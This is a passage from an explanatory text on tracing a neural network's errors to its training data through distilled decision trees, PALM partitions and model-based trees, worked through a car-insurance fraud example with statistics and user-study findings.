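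Sometimes a single readable tree isn't enough. Wu and colleagues argue that an explanation simple enough to understand is unlikely to be faithful to a network across all its inputs, so they worked region by region. The insurer could try the same with its existing network, growing one tree for injury claims and another for vehicle damage. It could also put a simple model in each leaf instead of a single class. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of growing such trees.

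The reviewer shouldn't try different depths until a tree reproduces the error she is tracing. With two classes and half a dozen trees, one will often match the network's output by luck, and its leaf would then be no better a lead than the other trees' leaves. If the tree that the insurer chose in advance doesn't reproduce the error, she should trace it by another method.

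## Using the tree only to divide the data, with a model in each region

An ordinary distilled tree gives every claim in a leaf the same class, so it needs enough leaves to reproduce the network's answers as well as to group the claims. It also can't test the free-text description, which the network uses. The insurer can avoid both problems by using the tree only to group the claims and putting a second model in each region to reproduce the network's answers.

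Krishnan and Wu designed PALM (Partition Aware Local Model) this way to link mispredicted inputs to training data. A shallow decision tree over readable features assigns each case to one of k sub-models. That sub-model, which can be as complex as the teacher, then predicts the teacher's label from all the features, including the text. In their car insurance example, claims over 10,000 dollars go to one sub-model, smaller claims where the claimant was at fault go to another, and the rest go to a third. If the network misjudges a claim for 12,000 dollars, the reviewer looks at the training claims over 10,000 dollars. Vidal and Ferry describe related hybrid models, which route each input either to a readable component or to a black box, whereas in PALM only the routing has to be readable.

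### How PALM finds the regions

The user chooses k and lists the readable features. The program then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher on every training case i and keep its label, ŷ_i.
2. Start k sub-models with random parameters θ_1 to θ_k.
3. Give each case a weight in each sub-model, w(i, j) = f(ŷ_i | x_i, θ_j). This is the probability that sub-model j gives to the teacher's label.
4. Move each sub-model's parameters a small step in the direction that makes the teacher's labels more probable, counting each case by its weight: θ_j ← θ_j + λ × Σ_i w(i, j) × ∇ log f(ŷ_i | x_i, θ_j), where λ sets the size of the step.
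5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the parameters settle.
6. Assign each case to the sub-model in which it has the highest weight.
7. Train a decision tree on the readable features to predict that assignment.

Suppose the insurer uses two simple sub-models. Each takes a score s, which summarises the description, and gives the probability of fraud as 1/(1 + e^(−θs)). The random starting values are θ_1 = 1.5 and θ_2 = −0.5. The last two columns give the probability of the teacher's label, which is also the claim's weight.

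| Training claim | Amount in dollars | Text score | Teacher's label | Sub-model 1 | Sub-model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9,000 | 1 | fraudulent | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| L | 6,500 | −2 | genuine | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| M | 1,800 | 3 | genuine | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| N | 900 | −2 | fraudulent | 0.05 | 0.73 |

By chance, sub-model 1 starts out better on the large claims and sub-model 2 on the small ones. With λ = 1, the four claims change θ_1 by 0.149, 0.090, −0.033 and −0.090, so θ_1 rises to 1.62. They change θ_2 by 0.235, 0.393, −0.447 and −0.393, so θ_2 falls to −0.71. Each sub-model improves on the claims it already predicted well. Sub-model 1 now gives the teacher's label a probability of 0.83 on claim K and 0.96 on claim L, and sub-model 2 gives it 0.89 on M and 0.81 on N.

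Without the weights, M and N would dominate the first update, because sub-model 1's predictions for them are so wrong. This would lower θ_1 to about −3.1, and the sub-model's predictions for K and L would then be wrong instead.

If the program stopped after this round, it would assign K and L to sub-model 1 and M and N to sub-model 2. A tree that can test only the readable columns would separate the two groups by amount. The text score never appears in the tree, although both sub-models depend on it.

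### Whether the sub-models really divide the work

Krishnan and Wu adapted the algorithm from earlier work on breaking a complex control policy into simpler ones. That work used different weights. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) weights each step of a demonstration by the probability that a given component produced it. These probabilities add up to one across the components, so a step that one component explains well counts for less in the others.

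PALM's printed formula uses the raw probability, which removes this competition. Since f × ∇ log f is ∇f, each sub-model updates as if the others didn't exist. Two of them can learn the same claims, and if each is as flexible as the network, each may learn to imitate the network everywhere. Differences between sub-models then depend on where they started and how soon training stops. Krishnan and Wu also describe the method in words, as a relative of k-means clustering. That version does divide the cases, because each case goes to the sub-model that predicts it best and only that sub-model learns from it.

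But this method can fail when there are only two classes. Suppose one sub-model calls every claim fraudulent and the other calls every claim genuine. For each claim, one of them agrees with the teacher, so assigning the claim to that sub-model gives a perfect fit. The assignment is then the same as the teacher's label, and a tree trained to predict it is an ordinary distilled tree.

The insurer can check for both failures by running every sub-model on every region. If all the sub-models match the network equally well in every region, the regions are arbitrary. If each sub-model predicts only one class, they add nothing.

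### What a misassigned case costs

The assignment in step 6 uses the teacher's label and, through the sub-models, the free text. The tree has neither, so it will send some cases to the wrong sub-model. Suppose the right sub-model matches the network on 98% of claims and a wrong one on 60%. Overall agreement is then 96.1% if the tree picks the right sub-model 95% of the time, and 92.3% if it does so 85% of the time.

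These cases also cause a problem for the reviewer. A claim may have shaped sub-model 2 during training but fall in sub-model 1's region of the finished tree. If she is tracing an error in region 2, that claim won't be on her list. The insurer could reduce the mismatch by retraining each sub-model on the claims that the finished tree assigns to it.

In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) instead retrain the gate, which assigns examples to sub-models. They freeze the sub-models and train the gate to make the combined prediction accurate. This is a better target than matching the original assignments, because a wrong assignment does no harm when both sub-models would give the same answer. On shop sales data, retraining lowered the typical error from 760 to 671 with a neural network gate and from 1,316 to 1,299 with a linear one.

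Those figures also give an idea of how much accuracy can be lost with a readable gate. Both versions used 20 linear sub-models, but the error was almost twice as high with the linear gate. A single linear model had an error of 1,499 and an ordinary neural network 458. In the group's time-series forecasts, however, the readable gate was about as accurate as the neural one, so the loss depends on whether simple rules can describe the division. Ismail and colleagues trained their models to predict the recorded outcomes, not to imitate a teacher, but the gate divides the data in both cases.

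### Why more regions lower the agreement

Adding leaves to an ordinary distilled tree usually raises fidelity until the tree starts to overfit, but in PALM, adding regions usually lowers it. If k is one, the single sub-model can be a copy of the network and agree with it almost perfectly, but its region contains all 8,192 training claims, so the reviewer learns nothing about which of them led to an error. As k rises, the regions get smaller, each sub-model has fewer cases to learn from, and the tree has more chances to send a case to the wrong sub-model.

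Krishnan and Wu measured this on two datasets, using 80% of each for training and 20% for testing. One held 506,244 films, which a neural network classified as horror or comedy from the title and plot description with 93% accuracy. The other held corporate donations to medical researchers, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. A smaller neural network predicted whether the research protocol allowed each donation with 82% accuracy, only one point better than a random forest. Agreement with the teacher fell as the number of sub-models, k, increased, but was still above 90% on both datasets with 16 sub-models.

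At 90% agreement, the lower bound on fidelity on errors is zero for the film network, because it was wrong on only about 7% of films. The donations network was wrong on 18%, so PALM must copy at least 44% of its errors. Krishnan and Wu don't report agreement on the errors alone.

The regions were also large. The training set had about 405,000 films, an average of about 25,300 for each of 16 sub-models. That is too many plot summaries for a person to read, but a program can search them for duplicates, missing fields or odd label counts. A developer can get shorter lists by growing the tree deeper than the number of sub-models requires, so that several leaves lead to the same sub-model, and then looking at one leaf at a time. The insurer's 8,192 claims would average 512 for each of 16 sub-models, which is close to a number one person could sample sensibly.

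### Whether the errors are concentrated

With ten sub-models, a single one accounted for 70% of the mispredictions on the film data, and two accounted for 78% of those on the donations data. Krishnan and Wu take this as evidence that mispredictions cluster in specific regions of the feature space.

That conclusion also requires knowing the share of all cases that those sub-models handle, which the text doesn't give. If errors are spread evenly, a sub-model that handles 70% of the films will receive about 70% of the errors. For several possible shares, the table gives the error rate on those films if they contain 70% of the errors, assuming that the network is wrong on 7% of the test films.

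| Share of all films in the sub-model | Error rate in the sub-model | Error rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 12% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 7% | 7% |
| 80% | 6% | 10.5% |

In the first row, the developer has found a region where the network does little better than a coin toss. In the last row, the sub-model that receives most of the errors has a lower error rate than the rest of the data.

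The sub-models can end up with very unequal shares of the data. Ismail and colleagues describe how a few sub-models can dominate during training, because those that start with larger weights learn faster and are then given still more cases. They added a penalty to prevent this, but PALM's published algorithm has none.

If the network classifies at least half of the donations correctly in the two sub-models with most of the errors, those sub-models must handle at least 0.18 × 0.78/0.5, or about 28%, of all donations. Two sub-models of average size would handle 20%. The errors may really be concentrated there, but at least part of the concentration probably comes from the regions being larger than average.

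An insurer that wants to use this result should compare error rates rather than shares of errors. Krishnan and Wu also flipped labels outside the regions and retrained, which tests more directly whether the training data in a region matters to an error.

### How much faster the search is

The abstract of the PALM paper describes queries as nearly 30 times faster than a nearest-neighbour search. The measured times are in seconds.

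| Method | Films | Donations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 35.61 | 22.11 |
| Nearest neighbours after reducing the number of dimensions | 12.34 | 6.97 |
| PALM | 0.334 | 0.31 |
| Nearest cluster | 0.07 | 0.06 |

PALM was 107 times faster than the plain search on the films and 71 times faster on the donations. It was 37 and 22 times faster than the search after dimension reduction, and the headline figure is close to the average of these two. Finding the nearest of ten clusters took about a fifth of PALM's time.

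An ordinary distilled tree would be about as fast as PALM, since both answer a query by following a path down a tree. A half-minute wait hardly matters to a reviewer who then spends five minutes on each file, but it does to a developer who wants to click through dozens of errors. PALM also takes more work beforehand, because it has to train k sub-models, which must be trainable by gradient steps.

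### Simple models in the leaves

PALM's sub-models can be as hard to read as the teacher. Model-based trees have a readable model in each leaf, usually an additive one:

prediction = b_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + … + h_p(x_p)

In an additive model, each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others. An extra thousand dollars in a claim changes the fraud score by the same amount whether the policy is new or old. If the network treats large claims differently on new and old policies (an interaction), one additive model can't fit both groups. Splitting the claims by policy age solves this because each group gets its own model. The splits therefore mark places where the network's rule changes.

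*Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes SLIM, a version developed at the bank Wells Fargo. SLIM fits an additive model to the teacher's scores, tries every feature and a set of thresholds as a split, fits a new model on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the squared error most. With 100 features and 50 thresholds each, choosing one split requires fitting 10,000 models. SLIM reduces the computation by sorting the cases into bins and computing the sums needed for the fit once per bin. It can then fit each candidate model by adding up the sums from the relevant bins.

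The resulting trees can be tiny. For a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, a tree with three leaves reproduced 98.6% of the variance in the model's predictions on test data. The first split separated working days from other days, and the second divided working days by temperature, at about 16 degrees Celsius. A tree with one constant per leaf would have needed many more leaves just to capture how rentals change through the day.

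The tree and the leaf models are also built together, so each model is fitted to exactly the cases that the tree sends it. This removes PALM's mismatch between assignment and region. But Hu and colleagues note that predictions can jump at a boundary between regions, so two nearly identical cases on either side may get quite different scores.

Herbinger and colleagues compared SLIM with three older methods, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. SLIM searches all features and thresholds together, which may favour features that offer many possible thresholds. The other three first use a statistical test to choose the feature and only then look for a threshold:

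- MOB tests whether the leaf model's parameters stay stable as a feature's value changes.
- CTree tests for a linear association between the feature and how each case would shift those parameters.
- GUIDE tests whether the leaf model's errors tend to be positive for some values of a feature and negative for others, and also tests pairs of features for interactions.

They ran each method 100 times on simulated data, with 1,000 training cases per run and linear models in the leaves. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variance in the teacher's predictions that the tree reproduces, and readability by the number of leaves. They measured stability by the Rand index, the share of all pairs of cases for which two trees agree on whether the pair belongs in the same leaf. The table gives the average number of leaves and the test R² when the teacher was XGBoost, a program that builds boosted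 trees.

| Method | Distinct subgroups | Smooth interaction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.3 leaves, 0.991 | 14.8 leaves, 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.2 leaves, 0.991 | 14.5 leaves, 0.976 |
| MOB | 14.6 leaves, 0.977 | 12.9 leaves, 0.991 | 14.9 leaves, 0.975 |
| CTree | 13.5 leaves, 0.956 | 14.1 leaves, 0.990 | 15.1 leaves, 0.974 |

The subgroup data had four groups, each with its own linear rule. SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four leaves in every run, while MOB and CTree mostly split on the feature whose effect differed between the groups rather than on the features that defined them. In data with a smooth interaction, one feature's effect changes gradually with another's value. Every method needed a dozen or more leaves to approximate that change in steps, and MOB and CTree were generally more stable on this kind of data.

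Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions, though they say a model with explicit pairwise interactions may suit smooth data better than any of these trees. They recommend MOB if the user can decide in advance which features to split on and which to use in the leaf models. An insurer could do this by splitting on policy columns and using numbers extracted from the text in the leaf models. These recommendations are based on simulations with at most six relevant features, and the leaf counts for SLIM and GUIDE depended heavily on the stopping rule.

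A good model-based tree can still be poor for tracing errors. In another simulation, where features had curved effects, SLIM needed about 20 leaves on average with linear leaf models but only about two with flexible curves. The two-leaf tree is much easier to read, but about half the training data would share a leaf with any error. Claims in the same leaf can also have different classes, because a leaf groups claims to which the network applies roughly the same formula. The reviewer would have to narrow the list further, for instance to claims with similar contributions from each feature.

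### Other ways to divide the work

*Generalised Linear Model Trees with Global Additive Effects* (2016) describes PALM trees, which are unrelated to Krishnan and Wu's program despite the similar name. A PALM tree is a model-based tree in which some effects are the same in every leaf. It was designed to find subgroups, such as patients who respond differently to a treatment.

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reverses PALM's layout by using a linear model to assign cases to regions and small decision trees to make the predictions. The linear model can draw a slanted boundary that a tree would need many splits to approximate. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) extend this design in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* by allowing different kinds of model in different regions. They report accuracy competitive with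 the all-tree version and with random forests.

The linear gate would make the regions harder for the reviewer to understand. It would describe a region by comparing weighted sums of the amount, the policy's age and every other column, and she couldn't easily tell from those sums what the claims have in common.

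## Tracing a misclassified input to training cases

Krishnan and Wu call debugging with their partitions "very simple", and finding the right region does take only a fraction of a second. Investigating the training data in it can take a reviewer days, and she may spend them on the wrong files or draw the wrong conclusion from the right ones. With an ordinary distilled tree, she can work in this order:

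1. Check that the tree gives the input the same wrong class as the network. If it doesn't, stop, because the path then explains a classification that the network never made.
2. Write out the path as a single rule.
3. List the training cases in the leaf, with the recorded label and the teacher's label of each.
4. Count the cases for each combination of the two labels.
5. Go back up the path and find the test after which the wrong class gained the most ground.
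6. Look at the cases on the other side of that test, and at those in the leaf's sibling, which differ from the leaf only in the last test.
7. Decide which files to read first, and read them.

### Following one claim down the tree

Suppose the insurer retrains its network on the same 8,192 claims and distills it into a new tree with 74 leaves. The new network still classifies the reviewer's fraudulent claim, $7,400 for a stolen car on a four-month-old policy, as genuine.

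The tree also classifies the claim as genuine, so the trace can go ahead. This agreement is weak evidence because most of the leaves predict genuine, but the reviewer can also compare probabilities. The network gives her claim a 4% chance of fraud, and its average for the training claims in the same leaf is 5%, so her claim looks typical of its leaf. If the network had given it 45%, something that the tree doesn't test would have been raising the estimate, and she could have learned little about it from the path.

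The path's three tests together make the rule "a theft claim for more than 5,000 dollars on a policy less than six months old". Each test leaves a smaller set of training claims.

| Set on the path | Training claims | Classified as fraudulent by the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8,192 | 819 | 10.0% |
| Over 5,000 dollars | 2,048 | 451 | 22.0% |
| Also on a policy under six months old | 512 | 31 | 6.1% |
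| Also a theft (the leaf) | 128 | 5 | 3.9% |

Genuine claims outnumber fraudulent ones in every row, so the reviewer can't look for the point where they become the majority. When the wrong class is also the common one, she should look for the test that removes most of the right class. She can compare tests by how they change the odds of fraud, which are the number of fraudulent claims divided by the number of genuine ones. At the top of the tree, the odds are 819/7,373, or 0.11. The test on the amount multiplies them by 2.5, the test on the policy's age divides them by 4.4, and the test for theft divides them by another 1.6.

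The error therefore arises in the set of 512. A claim for 7,400 dollars is at first considered more suspicious than average, but the age of the policy more than offsets this. The reviewer can now ask a narrower question, which is why the network treats large claims on new policies as safe.

She can compare the leaf with the claims on the other side of each test. Its sibling holds the other 384 large claims on new policies, all non-theft. The network classifies 26 of them (6.8%) as fraudulent, compared with 5 of the 128 (3.9%) in the leaf. A random draw of 128 from all 512 claims would contain five or fewer of the 31 classified as fraudulent about one time in six, so the network may hardly distinguish thefts from other claims in this group.

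The test on the policy's age separates much more. Its other side holds 1,536 large claims on older policies, and the network classifies 420 of them (27.3%) as fraudulent. The reviewer should compare both the labels in the two groups and how handlers arrived at them. If investigators visited 600 of the 1,536 claimants with older policies but only 12 of the 512 with new ones, the shortage of recorded frauds on new policies may just mean that investigators rarely looked for them.

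### Which files to read first

Reading all 128 files in the leaf would take almost 11 hours at five minutes each. The order matters because she may have to stop early, and because the first files will shape how she reads the rest.

The training cases could be ordered by closeness to the misclassified claim. An unweighted distance on the raw columns would treat a difference of one dollar like a difference of one month, so the amount would determine nearly all of the order. Rescaling the columns solves that problem. But distances between raw inputs seem to describe the data and not the inner workings of the model, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain a classifier with real training cases.

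There are ways to bring the model in. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the trained model itself as the measure of distance. For a neural network, Poché and colleagues give the version

distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

where h(x) is the list of values that the last hidden layer computes for input x, and the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) took a different approach, estimating how much each feature matters near the input and using those estimates to select the cases. The survey finds no agreement on which approach is best.

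Any of these rankings can mislead her. Two claims that are close in the last hidden layer will usually get the same class from the network, so most of the nearest files will be ones that it also classifies as genuine. After reading ten of them, she may start to think that the classification was right. She may also misread why the cases are close. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may assume that the colour matters while the model uses the shape. Where training data is sparse, the closest case can still be far away, so she needs to see the distances as well as the order.

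She can also sort the claims by how typical they are of the leaf, where the most typical claim is the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. Reading a handful of the most typical claims quickly shows her what the leaf contains and whether her claim belongs there. But this order puts anything rare at the bottom of the list, including the few frauds, isolated labelling mistakes and odd claims like her own.

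Neither order gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the files at the top aren't a random sample. A reasonable way to combine them is to start with the five claims in the leaf that the network did classify as fraudulent, since the nearest case with a different classification shows what would change the network's classification. She could then read the ten nearest and the ten most typical files, and take the rest in random order. If 25 of the 128 labels are wrong, ten files drawn at random will include at least one wrong label 90% of the time.

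### Recorded labels against the network's labels

All the counts so far come from the network. How to interpret them depends on the recorded labels, and the same leaf could have arisen in quite different ways.

| Training claims in the leaf | The network missed the pattern | The labels are wrong | The labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fraudulent, network fraudulent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recorded fraudulent, network genuine | 25 | 0 | 0 |
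| Recorded genuine, network fraudulent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded genuine, network genuine | 98 | 123 | 123 |
| Actual frauds, after reading every file | 30 | 30 | 5 |

The first four rows take little work to fill in, because the insurer already stores both labels for every claim. The last row takes 11 hours. Without it, the second and third columns are identical, because a network that has learned the handlers' mistakes agrees with the handlers. Comparing the two sets of labels therefore can't distinguish a badly labelled leaf from a well labelled one.

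In the leaf where handlers recorded 30 frauds, the network misses 25 of them, although it was trained on their labels. If the two sets of labels agree everywhere else, the recorded fraud rate along the path to this leaf is 10.3%, 23.2%, 10.9% and then 23.4%. In the handlers' labels, then, large claims on new policies are less often fraudulent than other large claims, unless they are thefts. The network has learned the lower rate for new policies but not the exception for thefts. Missing the exception lowers its training accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points (25 of 8,192 claims).

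The reviewer should still read some of the 25, because the network's prediction can also be right when the label is wrong. If the frauds are real, correcting labels won't help, and the engineers have to change the training. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, calls this a learner error if the training program could have produced a classifier that fits the labels but didn't. The program may have stopped before finding the best fit, or a penalty on complicated classifiers may have kept it from learning the exception. The engineers can test for this by retraining with a smaller penalty, training for longer, or counting each theft fraud several times. If no setting works, Meek calls it a representation error, and the network needs other features or a more flexible design.

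In the second column, handlers recorded only five frauds, and reading the cases turns up 25 more. The insurer should correct those 25 labels and retrain the network, but it also needs to find out where the mistakes came from. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) write in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that fraud labels often come from rules, because experts are scarce and proper investigations take a long time. If handlers were closing as genuine every theft claim that had a police report number, the same habit would have produced wrong labels in other leaves, and it would go on producing them until someone changed it.

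Software that searches for wrong labels could make matters worse in this leaf. George and colleagues sort regions of the data by how many cases they hold and how mixed the labels are. In a region with many cases, all from one class, they would consider a case from any other class mislabelled. They define a mislabelled case as one whose label has a true probability below some threshold, given the case's features. A program that estimated this probability from the recorded labels would get 5/128, or 3.9%, for fraud. With a threshold of 5%, it would flag the five frauds that the handlers caught and miss the 25 that they missed. Fraud detection is a task where rare cases matter most, and George and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not suit such tasks.

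### When the labels turn out to be right

In the last column, the reviewer has read 128 files and found nothing wrong with them. The network learned the pattern in its training data, where 123 of these claims were genuine and 5 were not, so "genuine" was the better guess for a claim of this description. Three possible explanations for the error remain, and they call for different remedies.

The network may be missing a feature, which the engineers can check by reading the investigator's report on the misclassified claim. If the fraud was discovered through something the insurer already knew when the claim arrived, such as a second policy on the same car, the engineers can add that information as a feature. If it was discovered only through a visit to the claimant, no added feature would have helped.

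Claims like this one may also be too rare in the training data. The leaf holds 128 claims, but if 120 of them concern cars stolen from the street and hers concerns a car stolen from a locked garage, at most eight are like hers. George and colleagues regard small groups with mixed labels as the hardest to interpret, since a rare but valid case looks the same as a mislabelled one. The insurer can address this by finding more garage thefts and having investigators settle them. Meek describes a related category, the boundary error, in which adding the misclassified input to the training data with its correct label yields a classifier that gets everything right. A very flexible network can meet this test by memorising the added claim, so the insurer should add several new garage thefts and keep others back to test on.

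Otherwise the claim is an exception, and it may be sensible to leave the network alone. The insurer can still send every claim in the leaf to an investigator. About four in a hundred will be fraudulent. If the fraudulent claims average 7,400 dollars and the investigator catches all of them, this saves money as long as each investigation costs less than about 290 dollars.

Wrong labels and missing features can be hard to tell apart. Meek shows why with a training set of two cases that have different labels. One label may be wrong, or the cases may differ in a feature that nobody recorded. The data is the same either way, so no program can decide between these explanations in general. For the insurer, the two cases might be theft claims that match in every column, one recorded as fraudulent and the other as genuine. A person who opens both files can often see which explanation is right. Meek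 suggests that the person check the labels first and add a feature only if the labels are correct.

For some simple classifiers, the person wouldn't need to read every training case in a leaf. Meek defines an invalidation set as a smallest possible training set on which the classifier still makes an error. For a linear classifier that fits the training labels whenever it can, this set has at most two more cases than there are features, so an insurer with 42 features would have to inspect at most 44 claims. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case, two cases are enough. Meek gives no such limit for neural networks.

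### Tracing many errors at once

A reviewer with a few hundred known errors can send them all down the tree and count how many reach each leaf, rather than tracing them one by one. As with PALM's sub-models, error rates matter more than counts, so she should divide each count by the number of new inputs that reach that leaf.

Suppose investigators have settled 3,700 new claims and found 222 errors, a rate of 6%. The tree has 74 leaves, so the average leaf receives 50 of these claims and three errors. The table shows four of the leaves. Its last column gives the number of leaves, out of 74 of the same size, that we would expect to have at least as high an error rate by chance if the true rate were 6% everywhere.

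| Leaf | New claims | Errors | Error rate | Probability of at least this many errors | Leaves expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims, older policies | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 13% | 9 |
| Vans, claimant at fault | 5 | 2 | 40% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Injury claims, new policies | 50 | 7 | 14% | 2.9% | 2.1 |
| Large thefts, new policies | 50 | 11 | 22% | 0.015% | 0.01 |

The first leaf has the most errors but an ordinary error rate. The leaf for vans has the highest rate, but that rate is based on only two errors. The leaf for injury claims is the easiest to misjudge, because its 14% error rate could be due to chance. Among 74 leaves of that size, chance alone would produce about two with a rate this high, and the probability of at least one is 89%. A test of that leaf alone would still count its rate, which is more than twice the average, as significant at the usual 5% level.

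The thefts are different because they easily pass a strict test. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the reviewer can require a probability below 0.05/74, or 0.07%, for any single leaf. This test can miss real but weaker faults. If she has enough errors, she can instead use half of them to pick out suspicious leaves and test only those leaves on the other half. Either way, the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but eleven claims from one dishonest garage are not, and as evidence they are closer to one error than to eleven.

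She can also use the error rate to avoid some reading. If the labels in the theft leaf were right and only 3.9% of such claims were fraudulent, a network that missed every fraud would make about two errors in 50 new claims. Eleven errors suggest that the true share of fraud is closer to a quarter. Either the training data contains frauds that the network didn't learn or the handlers didn't record, or such frauds have become more common since the insurer collected the data. This reasoning fails if investigators settle mainly the claims that already look suspicious, because the error rate among those claims will be higher than the rate among all such theft claims.

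She should count missed frauds and false alarms separately here too. A leaf labelled genuine reproduces every missed fraud that lands there and no false alarms, so the training claims in that leaf can help explain only the missed frauds.

### How practitioners go from an error to a remedy

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied what people do when they see an error together with related training data. They began in 2023 with ten interviews in fields such as health care, autonomous vehicles and human resources. Six interviewees built machine-learning systems and four used them. The users had little interest in training data, which they couldn't change. The builders mostly relied on standard models, put their effort into the data, and looked there first when something went wrong. None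 of the ten had heard of methods that trace a prediction to training cases.

In a follow-up survey in 2024, 31 people with experience developing models each worked through two imaginary tasks in a mock-up of a debugging tool. In one, a bird-recognition app had confused two kinds of bird. In the other, a bank's model had misjudged a loan applicant. The tool displayed training cases that affected the error, and participants chose how it should select and present them. They could ask for the effect of removing cases, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They also chose how to measure that effect and how many cases to see, from one to ten. Nguyen and colleagues had calculated the effects beforehand by retraining real models.

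No action was a clear favourite. Over both jobs, 39% of the choices were for extra weight, 38% for removal and 23% for changed labels, and these differences could easily be due to chance. There was no significant preference among the measures of effect either. But 64% of the choices were for ten cases, the most the tool allowed, and nobody asked for one or two. The survey can't show whether people would have wanted more than ten, but it does suggest that developers prefer a list of cases to the single most influential one.

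The written answers explained the spread. Participants began with a hypothesis about the cause, usually drawn from experience, and then picked the action that went with it. For example, someone who thought the training images of a bird were too similar wanted to collect more varied ones. The first two columns of the table below give hypotheses and actions from the study, matched by their descriptions. The third column applies each hypothesis to the insurer's leaf.

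| Hypothesis about the error | Proposed action | What the reviewer can check in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Remove or relabel cases, repair the labelling process | Whether a fresh reading agrees with the recorded labels |
| Incomplete training | Adjust the training settings | Whether the network gets many of its own training cases wrong |
| Too little variety | Collect specific new cases, or create some | Whether any training case closely resembles the input |
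| Unbalanced classes | Resample or reweight the data | How few frauds the leaf contains |
| A misleading feature | Find out which features the network used | Whether the cases share a detail that has nothing to do with fraud |

Some participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study wanted to see several similar errors together, because one error may be part of a larger problem. Others worried that changing the data to fix one error might disrupt the model's behaviour on other inputs. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and warn that the sample is small and the setting artificial. They recorded participants' preferences but didn't test whether anyone had identified the true cause of an error. A developer who asks to see relabelled cases because they suspect wrong labels may be mistaken about the cause.

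### Whether people find faults this way

The best evidence on that question is discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one class so that the model learned to rely on it. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw the training images ranked as most influential for a prediction, others saw another kind of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions.

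Participants who didn't know about the planted signal failed to detect the models' reliance on it with any of the explanations. Among those whom the researchers had told about it, the only method that helped was one that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only with visible signals. The ranked training images didn't help even then. A leaf gives the reviewer more than a list of influential cases, because it comes with a rule and a count of labels. But she faces the same difficulty, since she may not recognise a fault that is plainly visible in a file unless she already suspects it. She should therefore check every hypothesis in the table, not only the one she started with.

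Showing people similar training cases can make a classifier's errors seem more correct. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which 349 people judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits. Some participants saw the three nearest training images beside each classification. For a 6 that the network had classified as a 0, these might be zeros that looked like sixes. The others saw three unrelated images. On a correctness scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the nearest images rated wrong classifications higher than the others did (1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second). Ratings of right classifications hardly differed between the groups.

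The effect is small, and nearly everyone still recognised the errors as errors. But claim files are harder to judge than digits, and the nearest cases may have more influence on people who are unsure. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) notes that the earlier tests had all used familiar numerals rather than unfamiliar images.

Ford and colleagues also found that people became more lenient as they saw more errors. In the first experiment, the average rating of a wrong classification rose from 1.23 when 3% of the examples were wrong to 1.99 when 60% were. A reviewer who reads only errors and their neighbours may become more lenient in the same way. The insurer can reduce both effects by hiding the labels while the reviewer judges each file, and by mixing in files from the sibling leaf.

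Explanations that highlight features are no better at exposing wrong labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) flipped 10% of the training labels in a task of telling birds from dogs. The highlighted parts of an image looked much the same whether the model had learned from the image's right label or a wrong one, and participants in the user study relied mainly on the model's predictions.

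People are better at finding faults in data when they know the faults are there and have a tool to help. In *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018), ten participants had to clean a set of handwritten digits to which the researchers had added 3,330 wrong labels and five duplicates. The tool used a classifier to direct them to suspicious images. All ten greatly improved the data, and most said the tool's overviews helped them spot errors. They also found images that seemed mislabeled in the original dataset, which researchers had been using for years.

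Contrasting cases may help too. The method in *AIDE* (2024) shows training cases with the same label as the input beside cases with the opposite label. Its user study had 33 participants and no control group, so we can't tell from it how much the contrast added. The reviewer would need only 25 minutes to read the five claims in her leaf that the network classified as fraudulent.

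## Testing whether the traced cases caused the error

Suppose the reviewer has read all 128 claims in her leaf, which are large theft claims on policies less than six months old, and found 25 frauds that handlers had closed as genuine. She doesn't yet know whether the network would have classified her misclassified claim correctly if those 25 labels had been right.

### Sharing a leaf and having an effect

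The tree groups claims that pass the same tests, which the software chose to match the network's answers. The traced cases caused the error if changing them before training would have changed the network's answer. The tree can't settle that, because the insurer grew it from the finished network's answers, which don't show which training cases produced them. If an engineer had accidentally left one of the 128 files out of the training run, that file could not have affected the network, but the tree would still put it in the same leaf as the other 127.

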